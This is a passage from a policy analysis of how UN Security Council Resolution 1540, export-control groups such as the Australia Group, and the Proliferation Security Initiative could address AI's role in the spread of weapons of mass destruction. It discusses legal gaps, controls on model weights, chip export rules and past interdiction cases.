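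- 185 of the 193 UN members have submitted a first report. The chair gave the same number in 2023.
- 157 have named a national point of contact.
- 48 had submitted voluntary action plans by August 2025, up from 38 in 2023.
- The chair reported 33 requests for assistance from 24 states in August 2025.

These numbers measure reporting more than legislation. For example, UNODA's *1540er Issue #4* (2026), a newsletter on the resolution, notes that Liberia's last report dates from 2013, yet the country still counts as having reported. The newsletter also records that only six of the eleven members of the Association of Southeast Asian Nations have passed export-control legislation.

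The committee must finish its next comprehensive review by December 2027. It asked states to send updated information by the end of May 2026 and has begun revising the matrices. The review would be a convenient time to ask countries how their criminal laws treat AI. South Korea's representative pointed out in August 2025 that the committee last revised the matrix template in 2017 and suggested considering whether it still suits current science and technology.

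### Whether the text already covers AI

A note to the resolution defines related materials as materials, equipment and technology that could be used in the design, development, production or use of WMD or their means of delivery. The item must also be covered by a relevant treaty or multilateral arrangement, or be on a national control list. An AI model that could help someone develop WMD therefore falls outside the definition if no such treaty, arrangement or list covers it.

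A government can therefore bring a model within the definition by adding it to its own list, even if a neighbouring country leaves it off. Besides affecting export licensing, listing would oblige the government under paragraph 3 to make sure that the developer protected the model's weights against theft. The duty to account for listed items would be harder to apply to a model than to uranium, because copying a file leaves the original in place and an inspector would find nothing missing.

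Punzi (2024), in *New technologies and AI*, argues that the resolution seems to exclude dual-use technology altogether, since its provisions concern items whose specific purpose is to spread WMD. This reading is too narrow for "related materials", which are defined by what an item could be used for. It fits "means of delivery" better, as that term covers only unmanned systems "specially designed" to deliver WMD. The term would include an autonomous drone built to carry a chemical weapon but not a chatbot.

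The criminal-law duty in paragraph 2 does not depend on any list. Assistance can include advice, so someone who knowingly uses an AI system to draft a weapons plan for a terrorist group is assisting it. Someone who pays for the group's AI subscription, knowing its purpose, is financing it. Companies can commit these offences too, because the resolution defines a non-state actor as an individual or an entity. It is much less clear who has assisted a plot when the advice comes from software and no human chose to give it.

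### A hypothetical case

Suppose a science graduate spends several weeks using a commercial chatbot to plan the production of a banned biological agent for an attack. The graduate has not bought anything yet. Months earlier, outside testers had warned the developer in writing that the model gave useful answers to such requests, but the developer left its safeguards unchanged.

How easily the graduate could be prosecuted depends on the country. Many legal systems recognise an attempt only when a person has gone beyond preparation, and a saved conversation may not meet that test. If the law simply repeats the BWC's list of banned activities, lawyers could argue over whether a written plan counts as "developing" a weapon. The United Kingdom has broader offences, which include preparing for terrorist acts and collecting, without a reasonable excuse, information likely to be useful to a terrorist.

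Conspiracy charges would probably fail, because they require at least two people and a chatbot is not a person. Without AI, the graduate might have had to recruit a specialist, who would have been a second defendant and might have gone to the police. Using a chatbot avoids that risk but leaves a record on the developer's servers, unless the graduate runs an open-weight model privately.

The case against the developer is weaker. Laws on assistance generally require the helper to know about the crime or intend to further it. US federal law, for instance, punishes anyone who "knowingly assists" a foreign state or an organisation in developing a biological weapon. It also punishes distributing information about making WMD, but only if the distributor intends it to further a violent federal crime or knows that the recipient intends to use it for one. The testers had warned the developer that someone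 might misuse the model, but they had not identified this graduate.

If an employee had read the conversation and the company had kept the account open, prosecutors would have a much better case. They would still have to prove who knew what, and some countries, including Germany, impose only administrative fines on companies.

| Conduct | Offences that may apply | Likely gap |
|---|---|---|
| The graduate plans the agent alone | Development or attempt; preparing for terrorism in some countries | Planning before any purchase or laboratory work |
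| A friend pays for the chatbot, knowing why | Financing or assisting | Small, unless the law covers only listed terrorist groups |
| The developer discovers the plot and keeps serving the graduate | Assisting | Often no duty to tell the police; some countries do not prosecute companies |
| The developer ignores a general warning | Usually none; civil penalties in a few places | Reckless supply of dangerous help |
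| The developer publishes the weights and the graduate runs the model privately | Usually none for the developer | No account to close and no record to find |

The case is harder still if the graduate lives in one country and the developer is based in another, because each government may have only part of the evidence and its law may cover only some of the offences. Article VII of the CWC requires each party to apply its criminal law to its nationals wherever they act, but neither Resolution 1540 nor the BWC requires this.

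The most serious gap is reckless supply. A legislature could make it a crime to keep offering a model without reasonable safeguards after receiving a specific and credible warning. An offence based on awareness of the danger alone could criminalise the developers that test most thoroughly. Anthropic, for example, already treats its strongest models as able to help people with basic technical training make known weapons. Such an offence would also encourage companies to test less or avoid recording the results. A better offence would depend on what the developer did after the warning and would protect good-faith testing.

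A simpler law would require a company's staff to tell the police when they conclude that a user is probably planning a weapon. The threshold for reporting would have to be fairly high, since many legitimate scientists ask about dangerous pathogens. Some legislatures have preferred civil penalties. A 2025 California law, for example, allows penalties of up to $1 million against a large developer that breaks its own published safety rules.

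Resolution 1540 would support any of these laws but does not clearly require them. Because paragraph 2 does not specify what someone who assists must have known, a state that punishes only deliberate help can reasonably claim to comply.

### What governments have told the Council

Governments were raising AI in these briefings by 2023, when Mohamed Abushahab, an Emirati diplomat, warned that non-state actors could use it to acquire or develop WMD. Abushahab wanted governments and technology companies to develop safeguards together. In August 2025, Algeria's representative said that rapid technological change, including AI, had intensified the threat, and called for a balance between preventing misuse and protecting peaceful development.

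China went into more detail in March 2026, naming AI, 3D printing, gene editing and synthetic biology as sources of risk, according to UN Transcripts' *Non-proliferation of weapons of mass destruction* (2026). It urged all countries to strengthen oversight so that non-state actors could not abuse these technologies. It also wanted the UN to be the main channel for developing global rules, but opposed the "abuse of export controls". At the same meeting, the British diplomat Jennifer MacNaughtan said that the spread of new technologies had made the threat "more acute, not less" (*Resolution 1540 remains as important to international security today*). The United States, home to several of the leading AI developers, did not mention AI in its national statement.

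Russia disagreed, listing "the development of new technologies" as outside the committee's remit, along with sanctions and the fight against terrorism. This is hard to reconcile with Resolution 2663, which the Council adopted unanimously when it renewed the committee in 2022. As Punzi notes, that resolution addresses the risk that states and non-state actors will use rapid advances in science and technology to spread WMD. Russia has a stronger argument against making the committee a regulator of AI companies, a role that neither resolution gives it.

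Criminal law may be the easiest part of the subject to agree on. A law against helping terrorists build weapons does not restrict ordinary trade, so it avoids China's main complaint. It also concerns non-state actors, and Russia agrees that the committee exists to stop them.

### Why the committee moves slowly

Even an uncontroversial proposal has to pass through a committee that has struggled with routine work. In 2025, its members went through six drafts of an annual work programme without agreeing on any. The United States said China had blocked consensus by promoting a false account of how export controls affect trade. China denied this. In 2026, the first draft passed with minor changes. Laura Navalta, the British official who coordinated it, told UNODA that the drafters had deliberately avoided subjects likely to cause disagreement. That approach kept the committee working, but it also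 discourages proposals for work on AI.

The Group of Experts has similar difficulties. In March 2026, it had only six of its nine members, and it needs the committee's approval for its proposals. The United States wants less supervision of the experts, while Russia wants them under strict direction. American diplomats have accused Russia of keeping the experts away from events on sensitive subjects such as the development of synthetic pathogens, and of objecting to one expert's attendance at a forum on national implementation of the BWC. An expert who wanted to learn how AI affects biological weapons law would need to attend meetings like these.

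An unrelated dispute about Iran has also delayed the appointment of the committee's chair, because Council members choose the chairs of all their committees as a package. As Security Council Report's *July 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026) explains, the United States, Britain and France say that UN sanctions on Iran are back in force and that the Iran sanctions committee needs a chair. China and Russia say the sanctions ended in October 2025 and refuse to recognise that committee. The Council's monthly presidents have been doing the chairs' most urgent work. In the *Joint Press Stakeout on Subsidiary Bodies* (Latvia's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026), dated 19 August, the Council's current and incoming elected members complained that there were still no chairs, the longest delay in the Council's history.

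### The options for covering AI

The easiest option is to add questions to the matrix. The committee could ask whether a country's offences cover planning with software, whether companies can be liable, and whether developers must report suspected plots. The answers would show gaps in national laws without committing any country to a new rule.

A voluntary technical reference guide would go further. The committee completed its first guide, on the export-control duties in paragraph 3(d), in late 2025. A second could explain paragraph 2 and give examples of AI-assisted offences and different ways to define a developer's guilt. The first took about three years after Resolution 2663 provided for such guides in November 2022, so a second would probably not be ready before the 2027 review. Both options also need every committee member's agreement.

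VERTIC, a non-profit organisation in London, and the OPCW already offer governments model legislation for putting the weapons treaties into national law, and either could add provisions on AI. UNODA's *1540 TechHorizon Launched* describes a project, begun in September 2025, that brings together British specialists in AI, export control and weapons risks to support Security Council Resolution 1540. These specialists could contribute to the new provisions. Model laws have no official force, but a parliament can adopt them immediately. The few countries with leading AI developers could start with offences for companies. Every country needs offences for users, since a plotter can use a chatbot from almost anywhere.

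Punzi proposes that the Council widen Resolution 1540, with accompanying guidelines, to cover AI's influence on the development and spread of WMD. Part of the supporting argument is too broad, because Punzi suggests that generative AI could become a weapon of mass destruction through propaganda and political manipulation. That would turn a resolution about nuclear, chemical and biological weapons into one about public speech. A short resolution confirming that "assist" includes knowingly supplying help through an AI system would be easier to defend. VCDNP's *UNSCR 1540*, a paper from a Vienna research centre, recommends fuller implementation of the existing text in response to threats that include advances in AI. This seems more urgent for most countries, because a new clause on AI would achieve little where national law lacks the basic offences.

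Any new resolution would also need the permanent members to cooperate. Prokerala's *UNSC calls for new strategies to counter terrorists using AI, drones* reported that in September 2026 the Council unanimously adopted a press statement calling for a response to terrorists' use of AI, drones and other technologies. But press statements create no legal duties, and binding text is much harder to agree on. On 5 December, UN Secretary-General António Guterres described the Council as "paralysed" by conflicts among major powers, according to Global Issues' *‘Paralysed’ Security Council stalls UN chief election* (2026).

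### Should the Council legislate for everyone?

A new resolution would revive an objection first raised against Resolution 1540, that the Security Council should not legislate for all states. States normally take on legal duties by joining treaties, and the Council has traditionally used its emergency powers against particular threats. In 2004, its fifteen members instead adopted general rules for every state, with no end date, and five of those members could veto any proposal. At a 2007 debate summarised by Reaching Critical Will, Indonesia expressed unease about the Council's legislative role. Cuba objected to "deliberately ambiguous provisions" that might allow actions undermining the UN Charter and existing treaties. Both were among several states that complained that the focus on proliferation neglected disarmament.

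Supporters can reply that terrorists could operate from the country with the weakest laws while a new treaty slowly gathered ratifications. The Council had set a precedent in 2001, when it required every state to criminalise the financing of terrorism. Resolution 1540 lets each state write its own laws and does not change existing treaty rights. The 185 first reports suggest that most governments now accept its authority, although some may have reported mainly to avoid criticism.

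This reply is persuasive for a ban on knowingly helping someone build a weapon, which hardly any government would openly oppose, but less so for rules on how companies test or release AI models. The United States and China, where most of the leading developers are based, could veto duties that burdened their own companies and support those that mainly burdened others. Pakistan already warns that export-control groups must not become "exclusive syndicates" serving political and commercial interests, and a Council resolution regulating AI would attract the same complaint.

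## Controlling exports of equipment, software and AI models

Resolution 1540 requires every state to control exports of WMD-related items but doesn't list them. Many governments copy their lists from four export-control groups, including governments that belong to none of the groups. *The Australia Group at 40* (Brockmann, 2025) traces one of the four, the Australia Group, to the Iran–Iraq war of 1980–88, when a UN investigation of chemical attacks revealed that ingredients and equipment had come from several Western countries. Export rules differed between those countries, so a buyer who failed in one could try another. Australia brought the supplier countries together in 1985 to close such gaps. *As AI worsens WMD threat, Australia must lead response* (The Strategist, 2025) calls on Australia to take the same initiative against AI-enabled weapons.

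### The four groups

| Group | Members | What its lists cover | Treaty duty it serves | Russia and China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australia Group | 42 states and the EU | Ingredients for chemical weapons, pathogens, toxins, and equipment for producing them | Bans on helping others acquire these weapons (BWC Article III, CWC Article I) | Neither belongs |
| Nuclear Suppliers Group | 48 states | Nuclear material and equipment, with a separate list of dual-use goods | Safeguards on nuclear exports (NPT Article III.2) | Both belong |
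| Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) | 35 states | Missiles and drones that could deliver WMD, and technology for making them | No missile treaty exists; supports Resolution 1540's controls on means of delivery | Only Russia belongs |
| Wassenaar Arrangement | 42 states | Conventional arms and dual-use goods such as lasers, sensors and electronics | None on WMD | Only Russia belongs |

All four groups decide by consensus, and none of them can overrule a member's decision on a particular export.

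The NPT contains the most explicit duty to control exports. Article III.2 (reproduced in James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, 2026) forbids parties to provide nuclear material, or equipment especially designed to process, use or produce it, to a state without nuclear weapons unless the material is under safeguards. Neither the BWC nor the CWC has a comparable clause on dual-use equipment. Australia Group members base their controls on those treaties' general bans on assistance and undertake not to impede trade that could not contribute to a weapons programme.

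The MTCR dates from 1987. NTI's *Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR)* lists four non-members that formally follow its rules. Of the export control regimes, the Wassenaar Arrangement has the weakest link to WMD, but its members are the ones who discuss semiconductors and advanced computing, so proposals about AI hardware tend to go there.

### How an item gets onto a list and into law

In the Australia Group, a government that wants to control something new makes a proposal to the other members. Technical experts discuss the science in a standing group on new technologies. Licensing and policy officials then decide at the Implementation Meeting, usually without further approval from the annual plenary. Between meetings, members can use a silence procedure, under which a proposal passes if no member objects by a deadline.

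In August 2021, members agreed to control software for machines that synthesise DNA. This is the closest precedent for listing an AI design tool, because the software has large civilian benefits and is only occasionally relevant to weapons. The United States implemented the decision by requiring a licence to export the software to certain destinations, according to *New Export Controls on Software Capable of Contributing to Biological Weapons Proliferation*, a note from the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg.

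The European Union is slower to update its controls. The European Commission updates one list for all member states, and the European Parliament and the Council then have two months to object. The University of Liège's *Publication of the updated Annex I to Regulation 2021/821 for 2025* records that the update published in November 2025 carried over decisions the groups made in 2024. Developers can release several generations of AI models during such a delay.

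### An exporter's decision

A company with a foreign order has to work through four steps:

1. It compares the product with the control list. The Australia Group lists fermenters (vessels for growing microorganisms) that hold 20 litres or more, for example, so a company selling a 50-litre model needs a licence.
2. If the product is not on the list, the company considers the catch-all control. It still needs a licence if it knows, or its government has told it, that the product may serve a weapons programme. A 10-litre fermenter is unlisted, but the company may not simply ship one to a customer that it knows is working on biological weapons.
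3. The company applies for a licence, stating who will use the product and why. Officials check the application against intelligence and consider whether the buyer might pass the product on.
4. The government approves or refuses. If it refuses, it notifies the other members of the group. Under the "no undercut" policy, another member should consult the refusing government before approving essentially the same sale.

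*Use Cases for Emerging Technologies to Strengthen Export Controls on Biological Items* (Brockmann and Héau, 2025) explains that proliferators try to defeat this process with front companies and forged papers. Licensing offices also have growing workloads and, in most countries, too few staff to handle them. AI may help. South Korea's nuclear export-control institute already uses an AI system to make a first classification of large numbers of items for nuclear power plants and research reactors. Few other licensing authorities have announced anything similar, though customs agencies seem to be adopting AI faster.

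### Exports that never cross a border post

An engineer who emails a production manual abroad, or explains the process to someone there by telephone, has exported technology through an intangible technology transfer. The Australia Group's *Control List of Dual-Use Biological Equipment and Related Technology and Software* (2025) defines technology as specific information necessary for developing, producing or using a product. Technology can take the form of technical data, such as plans and formulae, or technical assistance, such as training and consulting.

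Customs officers cannot inspect information shared by telephone, so enforcement depends heavily on companies keeping records and reporting their own mistakes. US law also treats some disclosures to foreign nationals inside the United States as exports, called "deemed exports". The June 2026 order that made Anthropic block foreign nationals from its strongest models had a similar effect.

The Australia Group exempts three kinds of information from its technology controls:

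- information in the public domain, meaning that anyone may pass it on freely, even if it is under copyright
- basic scientific research, which seeks new knowledge and has no specific practical aim
- the minimum information necessary for a patent application

Software is also exempt if it is in the public domain, or if shops sell it without restriction and customers can install it without much help from the supplier. These exemptions protect ordinary science, and controlling information that anyone can already read would achieve little.

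Chatbots do not fit neatly into these categories. If a model in California gives a foreign user advice on producing a listed toxin, the advice looks like technical assistance. The advice would be exempt if it only repeated published papers, but a model can also combine papers into advice that nobody has published. The developer does not choose the words and may never see them, so it cannot apply for a licence before each answer.

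### Would the lists cover a biological design tool?

Suppose a biotechnology company trains a model to design proteins and keeps its weights private. It trains one copy further on data about a listed toxin, hoping to develop an antidote. A foreign laboratory asks to buy the weights of both versions.

The company would first check the Australia Group's software controls, which apply only where an entry specifically mentions software. The biological equipment list of October 2025 has one such entry, agreed in 2021, for DNA synthesis software. It covers software that is designed for the listed machines and can design and build functional genetic elements. The company's model runs on ordinary computers and was not designed for those machines, so the entry does not cover it. It is also unclear whether weights count as software, because the list defines software as a collection of programs, each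 a sequence of instructions, whereas weights are numbers that a separate program reads.

The technology controls come closer to covering AI models. They cover information directly associated with listed pathogens, toxins and equipment, and their examples of technical data include "models", although the drafters presumably meant engineering models. A general protein model is hard to describe as specific information necessary for producing a particular toxin. The version trained on toxin data fits that description more plausibly, and a cautious company would ask its licensing authority about it. The basic-research exemption probably would not apply, because developing an antidote is a practical aim.

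The catch-all control could apply to either version, but only if the company knew or had been told of a possible weapons use. Most developers know little about their customers' plans.

A new entry would have to describe a dangerous model in terms that an exporter could check. A fermenter is easy to describe this way because the manufacturer knows its volume. The simplest measure for an AI model is the amount of computation used to train it, but *Towards Responsible Governance of Biological Design Tools* (2023) warns that restricting computing power does not work for models as small as biological design tools. The entry would instead have to specify an ability, such as designing working variants of agents already on the group's lists, and how to test for it. Publishing the test might show attackers what to look for. Governments could keep it secret and run it themselves, perhaps through their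 AI security institutes, but developers would then find it harder to know whether they needed a licence.

The entry would also have to state that weights are controlled, including copies that someone has trained further. It would need a rule for remote access too, because the Australia Group defines an export as an actual shipment or transmission out of the country. A foreign customer who sends requests to the company's server receives designs but never the weights. Some of those designs might be controlled technology, but the current list does not directly address access to the model.

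Adding such models to the Australia Group's control lists could also bring them within Resolution 1540's definition of related materials. Every UN member would then arguably be obliged to control them, including those outside the group, which would have had no say in the wording.

### What happens once the weights are public

If a company posts a model's weights online for anyone to copy, the public-domain exemption frees them from export controls. The company might therefore need a licence to sell the model privately to one laboratory, but not to publish it worldwide. Some open-weight models come with terms that limit redistribution, so on a strict reading they are not in the public domain, though that would make little practical difference once copies had spread.

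Retraining, as with Evo 2, could also bypass the control. If a foreign laboratory retrained a harmless model in its own country, the version that met the new entry's definition would be created there, so no one would have exported it.

A government could close part of this gap by requiring a licence before publication. This would intrude on science much more than checking a sale does, and in the United States it would invite a constitutional challenge. The mathematician Daniel Bernstein brought one in the 1990s against export rules that prevented him from publishing encryption code, and the government relaxed the rules in 2000 before the courts had settled the issue. A court might accept a narrow restriction on models tuned to design toxins, because they could be used to kill people, whereas encryption code mainly protects them. A restriction on general protein models would be much harder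 to justify, because many laboratories use them for ordinary medical research.

### AI at the groups' meetings

The groups have discussed AI but have not publicly announced any controls on biological AI models. The Australia Group (2025) reported in July that members had discussed emerging technology, including AI, and "noted both its benefits and risks". The Australia Group (2026) used the same words the following June. Members agreed to other changes to the lists in both years and discussed controls on intangible transfers.

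The Wassenaar Arrangement's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2025 Outcomes* (2025) does not mention AI. Members updated entries on lasers, cameras and ceramic composites, and removed some temperature sensors that no longer had military significance. Their next plenary was due in December 2026. The Nuclear Suppliers Group (2026) described its 2025 plenary as reaffirming its guidelines and lists, with a seminar for African states. These groups deliberate confidentially, so members may have gone further in private than their public statements suggest.

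### National rules on model weights

The United States was the first to try a broad control on weights. According to GAO, the auditing office of the US Congress, the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 required licences to export advanced chips and the weights of the most advanced AI models. The threshold for weights was 10^26 computing operations in training. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* explains the main exceptions. Companies based in the United States and certain allied countries could still send closed weights to most destinations without a licence. Open-weight models were exempt, as were closed models less powerful than the best open one, so each stronger open release would have exempted more closed models.

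The AI Diffusion Rule never took full effect. In May 2025, two days before most companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. The Commerce Department has since formally repealed it, according to Gayed (2026), in *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)*.

Even if it had been in force, the rule would have done little about weapons of mass destruction. It could have delayed a hostile state seeking a copy of a leading closed language model. But most biological design tools fall far below the computing threshold, many are open, and anyone seeking a chatbot's help could still have used it remotely.

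China proposed its own controls on October 16, 2026. *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (AsiaOne, October 2026) reported that the draft covers 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters. It would apply to deploying restricted models overseas, but not to foreigners using them through websites, apps or programming interfaces. Technology already public through open-source releases or papers would be exempt, and open-source exports would get simplified licensing. Until the final list takes effect, exporters of the listed technologies must register in advance (*MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI*, ChinaTalk, October 2026).

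The Chinese commerce ministry named preventing misuse as one of its aims and said that most AI technology would remain freely exportable. If the provision on open-source exports requires developers to get even a simple licence before releasing new weights, China would have a control over open releases that the American rule lacked. Existing models would still be exempt as published technology, and chatbots would be exempt as remote access.

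### Chip controls have a different purpose

The best-known AI export controls apply to chips. Mark Bromley and Giovanna Maletta of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) wrote in June 2026 that US restrictions since 2018 have aimed to preserve US technological leadership and to stop China from using US technology to strengthen its armed forces. Neither aim comes from the BWC, CWC or NPT. Denying chips to a rival might slow its work on powerful models that could also help with weapons, but only as a side effect.

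The United States tightened the controls again in November 2026. BIS, the Commerce Department bureau that runs them, said the new rule would stop companies from evading restrictions by renting computing power in third countries (BIS, 2026). Under the rule, as described in Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), exporters now need a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre that provides significant computing power to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. They also need one to export these chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand because of the risk of diversion, with an exclusion for qualifying companies with US headquarters.

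Nobody knows how many AI chips are smuggled into China. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), a Center for a New American Security report by Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist, estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand there in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. This uncertainty exists even though chips are physical objects that only a few companies make and that have to travel by ship or plane. Model weights would be harder to control because they are far easier to move unnoticed.

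The rule on rented computing sets a useful precedent because it regulates remote access to computers that are not shipped to the user. Governments could use the same approach to control online access to design tools that could help someone develop weapons. It would do little to control small biological models, which researchers can often run on their own modest equipment.

### Deadlock, exclusion and the cost to science

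Russia has used its membership of the Nuclear Suppliers Group, the MTCR and the Wassenaar Arrangement to veto new entries. American interest has also faded. According to Bromley and Maletta, the Commerce Department reportedly restricted staff travel to Wassenaar meetings in March 2025 and sharply cut contact with foreign governments.

SIPRI's *Dual-use and arms trade controls* notes that the export control groups still made small updates in 2025, and that the EU and a growing number of states adopted controls that Russia had blocked at Wassenaar. But when states adopt controls separately, national lists begin to diverge, and outsiders have more reason to suspect that the lists serve commercial or political interests.

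Russia's veto matters less for biological tools, because Russia is not in the Australia Group. Brockmann finds that the group has the most consistent record of agreeing on list changes, although it meets at most twice a year and has had no major reform in a decade. Members are often reluctant to list a technology while it is still developing, because doing so may lose them business and the technical details soon change. This caution seems partly justified for AI models, since an entry based on what models could do in 2026 might be out of date before every member had written it into law.

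The complaint about exclusion is harder to answer. The Australia Group has admitted only Mexico and India since 2007, and any member can keep an applicant out. China applied in the 2000s, but its application stalled over members' concerns about its exports. China has since sponsored three UN General Assembly resolutions on the peaceful use of technology. Developing countries have used these resolutions to criticise the groups.

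The group's defenders reply that its lists are public and that any country may adopt them, as Albania and Montenegro formally did in 2025, joining Kazakhstan. This answer is reasonable when the group's members make most of the world's fermenters, but it is weaker for AI, because Chinese developers such as DeepSeek publish capable open-weight models that buyers could use instead if China ignored the list. Bromley and Maletta suggest reviewing China's pending applications, though they acknowledge that this would be highly challenging at present. Members could start with technical talks on biological models, which would not require them to share intelligence or decide whether China should join.

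Parties to the BWC have long disputed how much export controls hinder peaceful research. Controlled items can still be exported with a licence, and governments can issue general licences that cover many low-risk exports at once. But Brockmann and Héau report that small and medium-sized companies often struggle to work out whether they qualify for a general licence. Few university laboratories that build biological models have a lawyer who knows export law, so they would probably have the same trouble.

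Cremean (2025), in *AI Export Controls*, goes further and argues that many controls on AI software would fail because open models are already available and other countries can develop their own. Cremean compares AI with ammonium nitrate, a fertiliser that countries trade widely even though it can be used in bombs. The comparison fits general language models and most protein models better than it fits a closed model deliberately trained on a listed toxin, because such a model has far fewer legitimate buyers. A control-list entry limited to such models would impose little burden on science but would address only a small part of the problem.

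Before they agree on any control-list entry, Australia Group members could publish common guidance on how catch-all controls apply to model weights and remote access, with examples of customers who should raise suspicion. Brockmann recommends that the group put more emphasis on controls that do not depend on lists. The guidance would not affect weights that are already public, and it would work only if developers checked who their customers were. The OPCW's working group found that some vendors of chemistry tools barely do this.

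## Intercepting shipments on their way to weapons programmes

When a seller evades export licensing by lying about the customer or never applying, governments may still be able to stop the goods on the way. The main initiative for doing so is the Proliferation Security Initiative (PSI), which US President George W. Bush announced in Kraków, Poland, on 31 May 2003. Eleven countries agreed on its founding text that September, and any state can join by publicly endorsing it. The PSI's *Endorsing States List* (2024) has 116 names, and the total had not changed by June 2026.

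Under the Proliferation Security Initiative's *Statement of Interdiction Principles*, members promise to stop shipments of WMD, delivery systems and related materials, share information quickly and strengthen their own laws. They also agree to search suspect ships that fly their flag, to "seriously consider" letting other states do so, and to inspect suspect cargo that changes ships in their ports. These are political promises that apply only as far as national and international law allow.

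The PSI has no treaty, secretariat or budget of its own. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Proliferation Security Initiative (PSI)* (2018), an Operational Experts Group of 21 states plans its activities, mostly meetings and exercises. Naval boardings dominated the early exercises. But Dunne (2013), who ran counter-proliferation policy at Britain's customs authority, explains in *The Proliferation Security Initiative* that most actual interdictions take place in port, where customs officers detain containers of dual-use goods.

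The Australian Department of Defence (2025) reported that experts from 26 countries met in Tokyo in December 2025 for the Pacific Shield 25 exercise. Australian, Japanese, South Korean and American forces trained off the Japanese coast, while Japan's customs and police practised a port search in Tokyo Bay.

### Who may stop a ship or an aircraft

Joining the PSI gives a government no new legal powers. What it can do depends mainly on where the cargo is.

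| Location | Who can act | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Port | The port state, under its customs law | The law may not cover goods that are only passing through |
| Territorial sea, up to 12 nautical miles from the coast | The coastal state | Foreign ships have a right of innocent passage |
| International waters | The state whose flag the ship flies | Other states need its consent, with a few exceptions such as piracy and ships without a nationality |
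| National airspace | The state below, which can refuse passage or require a landing | It must not endanger the people on a civil aircraft |
| International airspace | Nobody, for a PSI interdiction | No legal basis |

Innocent passage is the most disputed of these limits. The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea lists twelve activities that make a ship's passage harmful to the coastal state, and carrying WMD is not among them. Most governments conclude that they cannot board a ship just for carrying them. Others think a coastal state could pass a law allowing it.

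A navy that wants to search a ship in international waters usually has to ask the flag state for permission. To speed this up, the United States has signed eleven bilateral boarding agreements, including with Panama, Liberia and the Marshall Islands, which have the three largest shipping registries. The Congressional Research Service notes that these agreements typically give the flag state two hours to refuse, and that permission to board may not include permission to seize the cargo. Ships and aircraft on government service are exempt from interdiction.

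A 2005 protocol to the main treaty on maritime terrorism requires states that ratify it to make carrying a nuclear, biological or chemical weapon by ship a crime. They must also criminalise carrying equipment, materials or software that would significantly help to make one, if the person intends that use. The protocol also sets rules for boarding ships with the flag state's consent. It took effect in 2010, but in 2013 some members of the PSI's expert group had still not signed it.

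UN Security Council sanctions provide the clearest grounds for seizing goods bound for a particular country, though customs officers still need a national law implementing them. Sanctions on North Korea have supported interdictions since 2006, but those on Iran are now a weaker basis. Participants in Pacific Shield 25 committed to enforcing the "recently reapplied" resolutions on Iran, which China and Russia regard as expired, so the two sides would disagree about whether a search of Iran-bound cargo had the Council's backing.

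### The So San and the BBC China

In December 2002, after a tip from American intelligence, a Spanish warship stopped the *So San*, a North Korean-owned freighter flying no flag. The Spanish could board it because it appeared to have no nationality. They found 15 Scud missiles, with warheads and fuel, under bags of cement. But North Korea had sold the missiles to Yemen and no law prohibited the sale, so the ship was allowed to deliver them.

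The embarrassment helped prompt the PSI, although the PSI alone would not have changed the outcome. Dunne points out that the international grounds for seizing such a cargo came only with the North Korea sanctions of 2006 and 2009. Even then, a seizure would have depended on whether the flag state had written those sanctions into its own law.

The *BBC China* case went much better. In October 2003, this German-owned ship was carrying parts for centrifuges, which enrich uranium, to Libya's secret nuclear programme. The smuggling network of the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan had supplied them. American, British, German and Italian officials worked together, and they unloaded the parts at the Italian port of Taranto. The ship's owner had agreed to divert it there, so nobody had to board it by force or settle a legal argument at sea.

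American officials repeatedly presented this interception as a PSI success. Boese reported in *Key U.S. Interdiction Initiative Claim Misrepresented* (2005) that it had not happened because of the PSI. According to Arms Control Today, John Wolf, a former US assistant secretary of state, and officials from other participating governments also said it was not a PSI operation. Secretary of State Condoleezza Rice then made the softer claim that the PSI had "provided the framework for action", as Arms Control Wonk's *Did You Get That Memo?* (2005) recounts. That claim is hard to test, since the four governments could have approached the shipowner without any initiative. The case is therefore weak evidence for the PSI, though it is good evidence for quiet cooperation with a shipping company.

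Other claims of success have the same problem. In 2006, a senior US official credited the PSI with helping to stop more than 30 shipments, but governments keep most interdictions secret to protect their sources, and there is no agreed rule for which ones count. According to Arms Control Today's *Interdiction Initiative Successes Assessed*, one of five examples that the United States gave in 2008 was a tip to a European government that a local supplier was preparing to send coolers to Iran. Such tips are useful, but allies also exchanged them before the PSI began in 2003.

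### Equipment bought on an AI system's advice

The PSI already covers laboratory equipment or chemical ingredients that someone buys on an AI system's advice. Its principles concern the cargo and its recipients, so they apply whether the buyer learned what to order from a chatbot, a textbook or a hired chemist.

Suppose a terrorist group uses a chatbot to choose equipment, then orders it through a front company. One PSI member learns of the order and warns another member whose port the container will pass through. If the container is being transferred to another ship there, customs officers may have enough time to find it and check the paperwork. If it is staying on board, they have much less time and often weaker powers. In both cases, they need enough information to identify the container and a reasonable suspicion about how the goods will be used. Some customs authorities must pay the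 costs if they detain goods that turn out to be lawful, which makes them reluctant to act on a weak tip.

AI could reduce the intelligence available for identifying suspect shipments. A capable model might suggest substitutes that are not on export control lists, or small orders from several sellers that look harmless separately. The Congressional Research Service observed in 2018 that purchases by terrorists may be harder for intelligence agencies to target than shipments to Iran or North Korea.

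However, the group's conversations may still be on the developer's servers, and they could reveal what the group plans to buy before anything ships. PSI members exchange warnings through government contacts, so the developer would first have to tell its own government, which many countries do not require. Members could run a tabletop exercise now in which the first warning comes from an AI company. The exercise would need no new law and would quickly show whether participants knew whom to contact.

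### Computing hardware for a weapons programme

Customs officers can stop AI chips because they are physical goods, but establishing legal grounds to do so is difficult. The PSI's principles do not define "related materials", but Dunne takes the term to mean dual-use goods destined for a weapons programme, whether or not they are on a control list. A crate of chips addressed to a nuclear weapons laboratory would qualify on that reading.

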